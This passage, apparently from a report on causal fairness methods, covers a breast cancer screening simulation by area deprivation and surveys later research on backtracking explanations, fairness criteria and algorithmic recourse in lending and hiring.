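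Tang and colleagues also use records from about 45,000 patients to study breast cancer screening. Even among white women, those in poorer areas had their first screening several years later on average. In a simulation, giving women in the poor area the rich area's pattern of screening ages raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings, an increase of about 7%. Nobody's race changes in this calculation, and a health service could try to bring about the improvement. They avoid making causal claims about what delays screening. The same caution applies to the incomes they report for African American women, because people with low incomes often have to live in deprived areas.

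### Uptake by late 2026

Researchers have used backtracking mainly to explain decisions, as in BRACE, Fatemi and colleagues' 2025 method. The fairness criteria seem to have had less influence. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues cited them as an application of backtracking, but tested their own methods only on synthetic models. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) also cites them.

Much of the new work on fairness and recourse uses other methods. Popoola and Sheppard match loan applicants with real people from the other group. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* builds effort parity into the training of credit-scoring models and analyses credit risk and profitability. Plecko (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, studies recourse through interventions on a person's features. These papers are weak evidence about what companies do privately, but adoption is likely to be slow because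 an auditor, who can often query a hiring system, will rarely have a causal model of applicants' lives that the employer and the applicants both accept.
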